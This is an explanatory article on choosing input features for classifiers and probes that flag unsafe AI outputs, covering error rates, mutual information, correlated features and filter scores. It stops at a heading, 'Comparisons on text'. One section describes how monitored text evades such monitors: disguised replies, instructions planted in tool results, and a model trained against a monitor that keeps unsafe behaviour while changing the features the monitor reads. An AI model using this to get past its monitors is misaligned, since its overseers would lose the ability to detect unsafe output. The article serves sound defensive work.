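# Choosing input features for classifiers that flag unsafe AI outputs

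## Monitors, features and error rates

A monitor is a classifier trained on labelled examples to flag unsafe AI outputs, using either the outputs themselves or signals the model produces along with them. Developers run monitors beside language models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved robust enough, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). When a monitor flags an exchange, the system can cut off the reply, send the exchange to a slower and more accurate classifier, or refer it to a human reviewer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage monitor built at Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that uses very little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

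A classifier computes with numbers, so someone must first choose which numbers will represent the text. Each of these numbers is a feature, a measured quantity that the classifier takes as input. An output's features, in a fixed order, make up its feature vector. The choice of features limits how well any classifier can perform, because no classifier can distinguish two outputs with the same feature vector.

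### One reply as three feature vectors

Suppose a user asks for help cleaning a bathroom and the model replies, "Do not mix bleach with ammonia. Bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas." The reply is safe, but it shares most of its words with unsafe replies.

The oldest way to turn text into numbers is to count words. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes the usual form, a vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary, holding the number of times that word occurs. Vocabularies run to hundreds of thousands of words, but removing the most common and the rarest may reduce them to 15,000. If those 15,000 include every word of the bleach reply, then "bleach" and "ammonia" have the value 2, ten other words have the value 1, and the other 14,988 positions are zero. The vector doesn't record word order, so the reply has exactly the same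 word counts as "Mix bleach with ammonia. Bleach and ammonia do not give off a toxic gas", which is false and dangerous.

Activations keep more of the context. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Because it also depends on the earlier tokens, the activation at "gas" generally differs between the warning and its dangerous counterpart. A reply has many tokens, so the monitor's builder usually reduces their activations to one vector, for instance by averaging them or taking only the last.

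A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form it computes

score = σ(w·x + b),

where x is the activation, w holds one learned weight for each number in x, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took x from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Cunningham and colleagues string the activations of all layers together and compute a score at every token, so that the system can stop a reply halfway. They also smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens, since otherwise one stray spike could block a harmless answer.

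A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that turns an activation into a much longer vector, almost all of it zeros, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Each position in the longer vector is an SAE feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise. For the bleach reply, the few active features might include one for household chemicals and one for warnings, but training doesn't guarantee features that are this easy to interpret.

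### Selecting features and computing new ones

Keeping the counts for "bleach", "ammonia" and "toxic" and throwing away the other 14,997 is feature selection. Adding up the counts of 200 chemical names to get one number, or replacing an activation of several thousand numbers with fifty weighted sums of them, is dimensionality reduction. After selection, the monitor has to measure only the features that survived. After dimensionality reduction it generally still has to measure all the originals, and then do some further arithmetic. Computing new features need not shorten the vector either, as the SAE shows. (In older writing the vocabulary differs a little: Guyon and Elisseeff call the raw quantities "variables" and keep "feature" for constructed ones, except where the difference has no effect on the method.)

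One reason to use fewer features is to save computation, which the monitor repeats for every output. The saving depends heavily on where the features come from. A probe needs almost no extra computation to get its inputs, because the monitored model has already computed its activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters. Trimming such a probe saves almost nothing at run time. Selection saves more when features need their own computation. Some of the monitors that Gao tests in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) take as inputs three forecasts of the monitored model's behaviour from a second model with 14 billion parameters, and dropping a forecast saves one language-model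 query. A redundant feature, which adds no information about the label once the others are included, takes as much computation to measure as a useful one.

Overfitting is the statistical reason to limit the number of features. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, and fitting the labels of m examples amounts to solving m equations. With more weights than examples, there is almost always an exact solution, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss, so an exact fit is no evidence that the classifier will label new outputs correctly. Guyon and Elisseeff give the example of gene data, with fewer than 100 patients and between 6,000 and 60,000 measurements on each. A developer with a few hundred confirmed unsafe outputs and 15,000 word counts has much the same problem. Overfitting is not always severe, though. Kramár and colleagues trained probes for 1,000 passes over their data and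 saw mild overfitting at worst.

Using fewer features also makes a classifier's decisions easier to understand. A reviewer can check a flag that rests on three named quantities, and can sometimes see at once that it is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for conversations that could lead to significant harm flagged a harmless question about picking up a food delivery through emergency exit doors. When they deleted the word "emergency", the flag went away. Tracing a mistake to one word is simple when the input is words, but it takes experiments like this when the input is several thousand unnamed numbers.

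A smaller set of features is not better in itself. When Cunningham and colleagues let their probe use fewer layers, more of their recorded attacks got past it, and the version with every layer did best.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

The true positive rate is the share of unsafe outputs that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an output raises both rates.

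AUC, short for "area under the curve", sums up all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores above a random safe one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of the unsafe case and S⁻ that of the safe one. Take two unsafe outputs with scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones with scores 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the unsafe output scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 gives a true positive rate of one half and a false positive rate of one third. At 0.7 the true positive rate is still one half and the false alarms are gone. A monitor that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

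These figures are meaningful only when measured on outputs the classifier was not trained on. Developers therefore split their labelled data into a training set, used to fit the weights, and a test set, reserved for the final measurement. Many also hold out a validation set for choosing settings such as the threshold. Kramár and colleagues keep each prompt in only one of the three sets. They also draw their test data from different kinds of traffic than their training data, because real use will differ from the training data too.

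When labelled examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The builder splits the data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the five results. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 this way. Feature selection that uses labels is part of training, so the builder must redo it in each round using only the four training parts.

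A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many unsafe cases when few false positives are allowed. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUC above 0.91 on test data unlike their training data, yet at a false positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. In one of Gao's tests, a probe with an AUC of 0.922 caught none of 38 unsafe cases once its threshold was set to allow 5% false positives. That test was smaller than the minimum of 40 unsafe cases Gao had set in advance, but a milder version of the pattern appears with better data. On McKenzie and colleagues' task, Gao's strongest monitor had an AUC of 0.957 and caught 64% with the same 5% allowance. AUC averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, most of which don't involve the few highest-scoring safe outputs that determine a strict threshold.

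Setting a strict threshold also requires many safe outputs. If the builder sets it at the highest score among m held-out safe outputs, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds a limit α is at most (1 − α)^m, provided that the m outputs are independent and resemble those in real use. Gao calculates that reducing this chance to 5% takes 59 safe outputs for a limit of 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a limit of 1% and 5,990 for a limit of 0.05%. The threshold can also stop being valid when the monitored model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates shift the false positive rate at a fixed threshold but hardly change the AUC.

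### Why the false positive rate has to be so low

Unsafe outputs are rare in ordinary use, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can flag more safe outputs than unsafe ones. If 1 in 1,000 of a million outputs is unsafe, a monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 900 unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 9,990 safe ones.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
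|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if π is the share of outputs that are unsafe, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

Catching every unsafe output would raise the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe from 8% to only 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with the true positive rate still at 90%, would raise it to 47%. So the useful way to compare two sets of features for a monitor like this one is by how many unsafe outputs each catches at a very low false positive rate.

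Unsafe outputs may be even rarer in real traffic. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents for five months, and IT Brief UK reports that tens of millions of agent runs set off about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or at most about 1 per 10,000 runs. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. The alert rate may differ from the rate of unsafe behaviour, since a monitor can miss some of it.

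In a month of real traffic from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.05% of queries, including both correct and mistaken flags. Its first stage passed on about 5.5%. That rate would be intolerable if each flag meant refusing a user, but a false alarm at this stage only sends the query to another classifier. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes read users' prompts to Google's Gemini models rather than the replies, set their threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They gave false alarms on legitimate computer security questions less weight than misses, and they expect and accept some of these.

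It also matters whether the false positive rate is measured per step or per task. When an agent works through a task in many steps, the monitor has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao points out that with a false positive rate of 5% per step and ten independent steps, 40% of safe tasks would set off at least one false alarm.

### Text that is written to pass the monitor

Every rate reported so far was measured on a test set, and it applies to real use only if real outputs resemble that test set. With a monitor, someone or something may be deliberately making the outputs differ from it. The monitored text can be adversarial in three ways.

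A user who wants unsafe output can phrase the request so that the model replies in a form the monitor passes. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised replies look harmless alone and can be recognised as unsafe only when read with the prompt, so their monitor takes both as input.

An agent that opens web pages or e-mails may read instructions that a third party has planted there, even though the user has done nothing wrong and the user's request contains no warning sign. The test in which Gao's probe caught none of the 38 cases was of this type. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, where a tool returns a result containing a hidden instruction. The monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would follow the instruction.

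Training may have rewarded the model for passing the monitor. If a developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor flags an output, training strengthens whatever leads to fewer flags. The model could draw fewer flags by giving up the unsafe behaviour, or by keeping it and producing it with different features, even if nobody intended that. Users and strangers who plant text can influence a model's activations only through the words it reads, whereas training changes the weights that compute the activations a probe takes as input.

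## Relevance, redundancy and correlated features

A feature's contribution to a monitor is easiest to define when nobody is manipulating the text, and even then it depends on the other features. Suppose a builder counts the chemical names and the hazard words ("toxic", "fumes") in each reply and finds that the two counts are correlated. Dropping one of them can have almost no effect on the monitor or can ruin it, and the builder can't tell which from the correlation alone.

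### Information about the label

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A label Y that is unsafe with probability p has entropy

H(Y) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the label is certain. The mutual information between a feature X and the label is the average reduction in this uncertainty from knowing the feature:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))].

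Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known, averaged over the values of X, and the sum runs over all combinations of feature value and label.

Suppose half of all outputs are unsafe, and 80% of the unsafe outputs and 20% of the safe ones name a chemical. Whether or not an output names a chemical, the more likely label has a probability of 80%, which reduces the uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The feature's mutual information with the label is the difference, 0.28 bits.

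Vergara and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information*, point out that mutual information detects any statistical relationship, while a correlation coefficient detects only linear ones. If outputs are unsafe whenever some score is far from zero in either direction, the score may have no correlation with the label and still determine it completely. A feature's mutual information with the label also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is unsafe, the label has only 0.011 bits of entropy, so no feature can provide more information about it than that, and a value measured on a balanced training set doesn't apply to real traffic.

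With two features, the quantity of interest is the conditional mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty from X₂ when the classifier already has X₁:

I(X₂;Y|X₁) = H(Y|X₁) − H(Y|X₁,X₂).

Adding this to I(X₁;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X₁) makes the two H(Y|X₁) terms cancel, and the result is the chain rule:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = I(X₁;Y) + I(X₂;Y|X₁).

The left side is the information in both features together, and I(X₁;Y) is what remains after dropping X₂. So dropping X₂ costs exactly I(X₂;Y|X₁) bits. An identity in Vergara and Estévez shows how dependence between the features enters into this cost:

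I(X₂;Y|X₁) = I(X₂;Y) − I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₂|Y).

Dependence between the features across the whole data set reduces the loss from dropping X₂, while dependence between them among outputs with the same label increases it. Vergara and Estévez call the first effect redundancy and the second complementarity.

A second yes-no feature might also occur in 80% of unsafe outputs and 20% of safe ones. If it is an exact copy of the first, the identity gives 0.28 − 1 + 0.72 = 0 bits, so dropping it loses no information. If the two features are independent within each class, they still agree on 68% of outputs, because both depend on the label. Their correlation is 0.36, but the last term, complementarity, is zero, and the second feature adds 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18 bits. *Feature Selection with Redundancy-complementariness Dispersion* (2015) argues that dependence between features is not enough to identify redundancy,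 and compares a feature's information about the label before and after accounting for the feature already chosen. Some popular scores for ranking features subtract a penalty for dependence but omit the complementarity term.

### Two features with normal distributions

Information in bits doesn't translate directly into error rates, so we use an example where both the correlation and the error rate are easy to calculate. Suppose safe and unsafe outputs are equally common. Within each class, two features each have a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is r. Let D be the vector of differences between the class means, and let S be the within-class covariance matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and r elsewhere.

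The best classifier for such data takes a weighted sum of the features, with weights S⁻¹D, and puts its threshold midway between the two class averages of that sum. Measured in within-class standard deviations of the sum, the class averages lie

d′ = √(Dᵀ S⁻¹ D)

apart. This distance is the separation. An output ends up on the wrong side of the threshold if it deviates from its class average by more than d′/2 in the wrong direction, so the error rate is Φ(−d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For two features, multiplying out gives

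d′² = D₁² + (D₂ − rD₁)² / (1 − r²).

The term D₁² is what X₁ achieves alone, and the other term is what X₂ adds. X₂ adds nothing exactly when D₂ = rD₁.

| Features used | Difference in means | r within classes | Correlation over all data | d′ | Error | Unsafe caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 2 | – | – | 2.00 | 15.9% | 37% |
| Both | (2, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 2.83 | 7.9% | 69% |
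| Both | (2, 2) | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.05 | 15.2% | 39% |
| Both | (2, 2) | −0.9 | 0.05 | 8.94 | 0.0004% | over 99.9% |
| Both | (2, 0) | 0.9 | 0.64 | 4.59 | 1.1% | 99% |
| Both | (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 15.9% | 37% |

When the class means differ by (2, 2) and r = 0, each feature is the same signal with its own independent noise. Averaging the two features keeps the difference between the classes at 2 and reduces the noise by a factor of √2, which halves the error. Guyon and Elisseeff use this case as their first constructed example, with class centres at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and conclude that such "presumably redundant" features are not truly redundant. Over all the data, the two features have a correlation of 0.5, which comes entirely from the label.

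When r is 0.9, the two features share most of their noise, so averaging them removes little of it. Dropping one feature raises the error only from 15.2% to 15.9%. At a false positive rate of 1%, dropping one lowers the share of unsafe outputs caught from 39% to 37%, whereas at r = 0 the share falls from 69% to 37%. In Guyon and Elisseeff's version, the points of each class form a narrow cloud stretched along the line between the class centres, with a standard deviation of √2 along the line and 0.1 across it, which gives a within-class correlation of about 0.99. As the cloud narrows to a line, the advantage of using both features disappears.

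Stretching the clouds across the line instead makes r negative. Noise that pushes one feature up then pushes the other down, so it cancels in the sum, and at r = −0.9 the classifier makes about four errors per million outputs. A builder who looked only at the correlation over all the data would see 0.05, because both features rise with the label, which almost cancels their tendency to move in opposite directions within each class. Strong positive correlation can allow the same gains, since reversing the sign of X₂ makes the within-class correlation 0.9 and the difference in means (2, −2) but leaves every error rate unchanged.

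When the class means differ by (2, 0), X₂ has the same distribution in both classes, so a classifier that uses it alone does no better than chance. Adding it to X₁ still cuts the error from 15.9% to 1.1%, because X₂ measures most of the noise in X₁. The combination X₁ − 0.9X₂ keeps the difference of 2 between the class means, but its variance within each class is only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. In a monitor, X₁ might be the count of hazard words and X₂ a measure of how technical the reply is, with safe and unsafe replies equally technical on average. Twenty hazard words are less suspicious in a dense chemistry lesson than in a chatty paragraph, and X₂ lets the classifier account for this. Guyon and Elisseeff use the same case to warn against ranking features one at a time and discarding the weakest before training.

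In the last row of the table, by contrast, the difference is (2, 1) and r = 0.5, so D₂ = rD₁ and dropping X₂ does not increase the error. Yet the features have almost the same correlation over all the data as in the row above, where dropping X₂ multiplies the error by more than ten.

X₂ meets this condition when it is just a copy of X₁ with added noise that is unrelated to the label. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, simulated five useful features and a noisy copy of each. They trained linear classifiers on sets of 10 to 100 examples, and the classifiers without the copies made fewer errors on average because they had fewer weights to overfit. The simulation doesn't show whether real monitors contain such copies. The layers that Cunningham and colleagues (2026) left out of their smaller probes seem not to have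 been copies, since more attacks got past those probes.

### Exclusive-or

Two features can each be useless alone. Suppose users ask either "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" or "Is it dangerous to mix bleach and ammonia?", and the model answers in one word.

| | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it safe …?" | Unsafe output | Safe output |
| "Is it dangerous …?" | Safe output | Unsafe output |

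In this example, the output is unsafe when either the question contains "dangerous" or the answer is yes, but not both. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or. If all four combinations are equally common, half of the "yes" answers are unsafe and so are half of the "no" answers. The answer alone therefore has zero mutual information with the label, and so does the wording of the question. Together they determine the label, so once one feature is known, the other provides a full bit of information about it (I(X₂;Y|X₁) = 1). The two features are also uncorrelated with each other. Guyon and Elisseeff draw this case as four clusters of points at the corners of a square, with the classes on opposite diagonals.

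A builder who scores each feature separately would drop both, and the error would be 50% instead of zero. Keeping both doesn't help a linear classifier, because no straight line separates the two diagonals. The builder can fix this by coding each feature as +1 or −1 and adding their product as a third feature, which here determines the label by itself. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding such products when a builder suspects that features depend on one another. A probe may not need the extra feature, since the activation at the answer also depends on the question.

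No method can rule out cases like exclusive-or by examining features one at a time, even though such cases look contrived. Peña and Nilsson, in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification*, consider the lowest error that any classifier could reach with each subset of the features. A subset can never do better than a larger set that contains it, but they prove that every ranking consistent with this restriction occurs for some distribution of the data. To be certain of finding the best 10 features out of 50, a builder would therefore have to compare all roughly 10 billion subsets of that size.

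### Strong and weak relevance

Because of these cases, *Wrappers for feature subset selection* (Kohavi and John, 1997) distinguishes two degrees of relevance. Its definitions refer to the Bayes classifier, which uses the true probabilities to pick the most probable label given the features. No classifier with the same features makes fewer errors, and extra features never increase its errors, because it can ignore them.

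A feature is strongly relevant if removing it, and nothing else, makes the Bayes classifier worse. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but would improve a Bayes classifier that has only some subset S of the other features. A feature that meets neither condition is irrelevant. Vergara and Estévez express the same three levels as conditional mutual information:

- strongly relevant: I(X;Y | all other features) > 0
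- weakly relevant: I(X;Y | all other features) = 0, but I(X;Y | S) > 0 for some S
- irrelevant: I(X;Y | S) = 0 for every S

Kohavi and John illustrate the levels with five yes-no features, and their example can be adapted to the bleach questions. The features are whether the answer is "yes", whether the question contains "safe", whether it contains "dangerous", whether the user wrote before noon, and whether the user wrote after noon. The answer is strongly relevant. "Safe" and "dangerous" are weakly relevant because either can replace the other, and the two times of day are irrelevant. All five would be irrelevant under a simpler definition, in which a feature is relevant only if it changes the probability of the label by itself.

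Both weakly relevant features in this example are redundant, since each adds nothing once the classifier has the other four, but dropping both would make the label unpredictable. Whether a feature is redundant depends on which other features remain, so the builder has to check again after each removal. In an even simpler example from Vergara and Estévez, the only informative feature appears twice. Neither copy is strongly relevant, so a builder who keeps only strongly relevant features ends up with none. Yu and Liu (2004), in *Efficient Feature Selection via Analysis of Relevance and Redundancy*, therefore analyze redundancy separately, after the search for relevant features.

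The definitions leave unclear whether a relevant feature must improve accuracy or only change the probability of a label, and the difference matters for monitors. Kohavi and John describe strong relevance in words as a loss of accuracy when the feature is removed, but their formula requires only that the feature change the probability of a label. Nilsson and colleagues show that a feature can satisfy the formula without affecting accuracy. For example, if a feature x lies between 0 and 1 and one label has probability x/2, that probability varies with x, but the other label is always more likely, so the Bayes classifier gives the same answer with or without x.

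When unsafe outputs are rare, even an informative feature usually leaves "safe" as the more probable label. Say 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe, and some phrase occurs in 10% of unsafe outputs and 0.1% of safe ones. The phrase raises the probability that an output is unsafe from 0.1% to about 9%. A classifier that minimises errors would still pass the output, so the phrase would appear worthless. But it would be very useful to a monitor that refers its most suspicious outputs to a second classifier. Peña and Nilsson advise builders to decide before selecting features whether they need only a label or also a degree of confidence in it, because the best features for each generally differ. A monitor with an adjustable threshold needs the degree of confidence.

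### Markov blankets

Koller and Sahami (1996), in *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, propose eliminating a feature if it gives little or no information beyond what the remaining features already contain. Their criterion uses the Markov blanket. A set M of other features is a Markov blanket for X if, given M, the feature X carries no further information about the label or about any of the features outside M:

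p(Y, R | M, X) = p(Y, R | M),

where R stands for all features other than X and those in M.

The condition includes R as well as the label because a feature that is uninformative alone can be informative in combination with others. In the bleach questions, suppose the features are the answer and the question's wording, and M is the empty set. The wording alone carries no information about the label, so a condition on Y alone would allow the builder to drop it. But the wording does carry information about the label and the answer taken together, since "yes" always goes with an unsafe output when the question contains "safe". The empty set is therefore not a Markov blanket for the wording, and the wording stays. The stricter condition also helps when features are removed one by one, because, as Guyon and Elisseeff note, a feature removed for having a Markov blanket remains unnecessary at every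 later stage.

*Theoretical Evaluation of Feature Selection Methods based on Mutual Information* (2016) describes a procedure for removing redundant features. It starts with all the relevant features and repeatedly removes one that has a Markov blanket among those remaining, until none does. If "safe" and "dangerous" are separate features, each is a Markov blanket for the other. Removing one leaves the other without a blanket, so it stays. The final set isn't unique, because the builder could have removed either.

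Nilsson and colleagues consider distributions in which every combination of feature values can occur, which excludes exact copies. The features needed to predict the label's probability are then exactly the strongly relevant ones, so a builder can discard all the others at once. They argue that measurement noise puts most real data in this simpler class, with noise-free data as an exception. Some features computed from text are noise-free in this sense. For example, the total word count is the sum of the counts for individual words. Kohavi and John mention categories coded with one position per value, which a monitor might use to record the language of a request. Each position can be worked out from the others and is therefore redundant, but dropping them all would lose the language.

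Near-copies pose the same danger. In the Gaussian example with means that differ by (2, 2) and r = 0.9, both features are strongly relevant, but each lowers the error by only 0.7 percentage points once the other is present. A builder who discarded all features that contribute less than one point at once would lose both, and the classifier could only guess.

Applying the criterion exactly also takes a great deal of data. One way to estimate conditional mutual information is to count how often each combination of feature values occurs with each label. Twenty yes-no features and a two-valued label have 2²¹ combinations, more than two million, and most would never appear in a labelled set of realistic size. Koller and Sahami call the theoretically optimal method computationally intractable and offer an approximation.

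### When a correlated feature is safe to drop

The usual argument for dropping a correlated feature has four steps:

1. X₁ and X₂ are highly correlated.
2. Therefore X₂ adds no information about the label once the classifier has X₁.
3. Therefore a classifier trained without X₂ makes no more errors than one trained with it.
4. Therefore the monitor makes no more errors in use.

If the correlation between X₁ and X₂ is exactly 1 or −1, X₂ is redundant because it is a linear function of X₁. At weaker correlations, X₂ is redundant only if the part of it that X₁ doesn't predict is unrelated to the label. A noisy copy of X₁ is therefore redundant at any correlation, while a feature that measures the noise in X₁ is not redundant even at a correlation of 0.9. Telling these cases apart requires labeled data. In the Gaussian setting, the builder would compare D₂ with rD₁. In general, the builder would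 train the classifier with and without X₂ and compare how many unsafe outputs each version catches at the false positive rate the monitor will use.

If X₂ adds no information beyond X₁, a Bayes classifier loses nothing without it, but a real classifier may be unable to extract from X₁ what X₂ supplied in a usable form. For example, X₁ could be the earlier score that signals danger when it is far from zero in either direction, and X₂ could be its absolute value. X₂ adds no information because it can be calculated from X₁, but a linear classifier does very well with X₂ and poorly with X₁ alone.

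The restriction can also have the opposite effect, so that a classifier performs better without a feature. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, counts the same evidence twice if it receives two copies of a feature. Kohavi and John observe that its performance may fall quickly when correlated features are added, even relevant ones. Irrelevant features harm other methods, such as decision trees, which classify by a sequence of tests on single features. In an example from Kohavi and John's 1997 paper, a decision tree had an error of 24.3% on an artificial problem with three relevant and three irrelevant features, and 11.1% with only the relevant ones. Such harm seems smaller for current probes, since Kramár and colleagues saw at most mild overfitting in 2026.

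The argument also depends on the builder knowing how much information each feature carries, but the builder estimates this from a sample. Kohavi and John imagine medical records that include each patient's social security number. Because the number identifies every patient in the training set, it predicts every diagnosis in that set. An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient set of features would keep the number, discard the symptoms as redundant, and fail on new patients. A conversation ID would have the same effect in a monitor.

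The last step, from training to use, depends on the usually unstated assumption that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Every quantity in the argument, including a feature's redundancy, is specific to one distribution. Guyon and Elisseeff point out that mutual information limits the error of any classifier, but only "for the given distribution".

Keeping a correlated feature can increase errors if the distribution changes. When the means differ by (2, 0), the trained classifier computes X₁ − 0.9X₂ and has an error rate of 1.1%. Suppose that in real traffic the hazard-word count no longer varies with how technical a reply is, so that r falls from 0.9 to 0 with all else unchanged. Subtracting 0.9X₂ then adds noise instead of removing it, and the error rate rises to 22.9%. A classifier that used X₁ alone would have stayed at 15.9%.

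Dropping a redundant feature can also be a mistake. When the class means differ by (2, 2) and r is 0.9, discarding X₂ initially loses almost nothing. But if an update to the monitored model later makes X₁ the same for safe and unsafe outputs, a monitor that relies on X₁ alone can only guess, while X₂ may still separate them. Someone can also cause this failure deliberately by rewriting unsafe text to change X₁.

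## Filter methods

The most direct way to test whether a feature is worth keeping is to train the classifier with and without it. For 15,000 word counts, testing each one would take 15,000 training runs, and testing combinations would take far more. Filter methods avoid this by scoring features with a statistic computed from the labelled data.

### Scoring, sorting and cutting

The builder scores each feature on the training set, sorts the features by score, and keeps the top k. To choose k, the builder can train the classifier on the top 10, 100 and 1,000 features and see which version does best on validation data. That takes a few training runs instead of thousands.

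The simplest scores are for features that are either present in an output or absent, such as a word. Let t be the share of unsafe outputs that contain the feature, and f the share of safe outputs that contain it. A monitor that flagged every output with the feature would have t as its true positive rate and f as its false positive rate. Four scores for such features are:

- Rate difference: |t − f|.
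- Chi-square: Σ (O − E)² / E. The sum runs over the four combinations of feature (present or absent) and label (unsafe or safe). O is the number of outputs with that combination, and E is the number to expect if the feature were unrelated to the label.
- Information gain: H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is another name for the mutual information between the feature and the label.
- Bi-normal separation: |Φ⁻¹(t) − Φ⁻¹(f)|, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.

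*An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification* (Forman, 2003) introduced bi-normal separation. If each output has a hidden, normally distributed quantity, and the feature appears whenever this quantity exceeds a threshold, the score is the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations, which is d′ from the Gaussian examples. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near zero, lowering f from 1% to 0.1% adds as much to the score as raising t from 50% to 78%. The rate difference grows by only 0.009 in the first case and 0.28 in the second.

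### A common feature and a rare one

Suppose a builder has 1,000 labelled outputs, 100 of them unsafe. Feature A appears in 60 unsafe and 90 safe outputs, so its rate among unsafe outputs is t = 0.6 and its rate among safe outputs is f = 0.1. Feature B appears in 20 unsafe outputs and no safe ones, so t = 0.2 and f = 0.

| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 176 | 184 | B |
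| Information gain (bits) | 0.091 | 0.069 | A |
| Rate difference | 0.5 | 0.2 | A |
| Bi-normal separation | 1.53 | 2.45 | B |

Most of B's chi-square score comes from the unsafe outputs that contain B. All 20 outputs containing B are unsafe, but only 2 would be expected to be if B were unrelated to the label. This difference contributes (20 − 2)²/2 = 162 of the 184 points. Forman warns that chi-square behaves erratically when expected counts are very small. Bi-normal separation would give B an infinite score, because B never appears in safe outputs and Φ⁻¹(0) is infinite. Forman replaces a rate of zero with 0.0005, and B scores higher than A for any replacement below about 0.009.

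For a yes-no feature, the rate difference t − f determines the AUC, which is ½ + (t − f)/2, or 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B. Both measures are poor guides to how many unsafe outputs a monitor can catch at a strict threshold.

A monitor with a 1% limit on its false positive rate can't flag every output that contains A, because that would flag 10% of safe outputs. It could stay within the limit by flagging a random tenth of the outputs that contain A, but it would then catch only 6% of unsafe outputs. Flagging every output that contains B would catch 20% of unsafe outputs. B's false positive rate is probably not zero, but if B is absent from 900 safe outputs that played no part in selecting it, the rate is below 0.33% with 95% confidence. In a million outputs of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe, A would flag 600 unsafe outputs and 99,900 safe ones. B would flag 200 unsafe outputs and, if its rate is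 within that bound, at most about 3,300 safe ones. A may still help in combination with other features, but a filter that kept A and dropped B would remove the more useful feature for a monitor with a strict false positive limit.

Chi-square and information gain also depend on how common unsafe outputs are in the sample, even when t and f stay the same. The next table gives both scores for A and B at three rates of unsafe outputs, with chi-square calculated for 1,000 outputs.

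| Share of outputs that are unsafe | Chi-square, A | Chi-square, B | Information gain, A | Information gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 275 | 111 | 0.214 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 176 | 184 | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 200 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |

Both scores rank A first on a balanced training set, but B first when 1 output in 1,000 is unsafe. A builder with a balanced training set can correct for this by calculating the scores from t, f and the share of unsafe outputs expected in real use. This correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If B's true rate in safe outputs were 0.33%, information gain at 1 in 1,000 would be slightly higher for A (0.0011 bits, against 0.0009 for B), while chi-square would still rank B first.

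Scores that favour rare features also select more features that are associated with the label only by chance. If a word is unrelated to the label and occurs in three of the 1,000 outputs, the probability that all three are unsafe is about 1 in 1,000. Among 5,000 such words, about five would therefore occur only in unsafe outputs. Each would have a bi-normal separation of 1.41, almost as high as A's, but an information gain of 0.010 bits, about a ninth of A's.

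People who build classifiers often delete the rarest words before scoring the rest. In Forman's collection of computer science abstracts, deleting words that occurred fewer than three times removed 7,333 of the 12,500 words. Raising the cut-off to as many as 25 occurrences generally made the classifier worse, so Forman recommends a low cut-off followed by a strict filter.

### Comparisons on text

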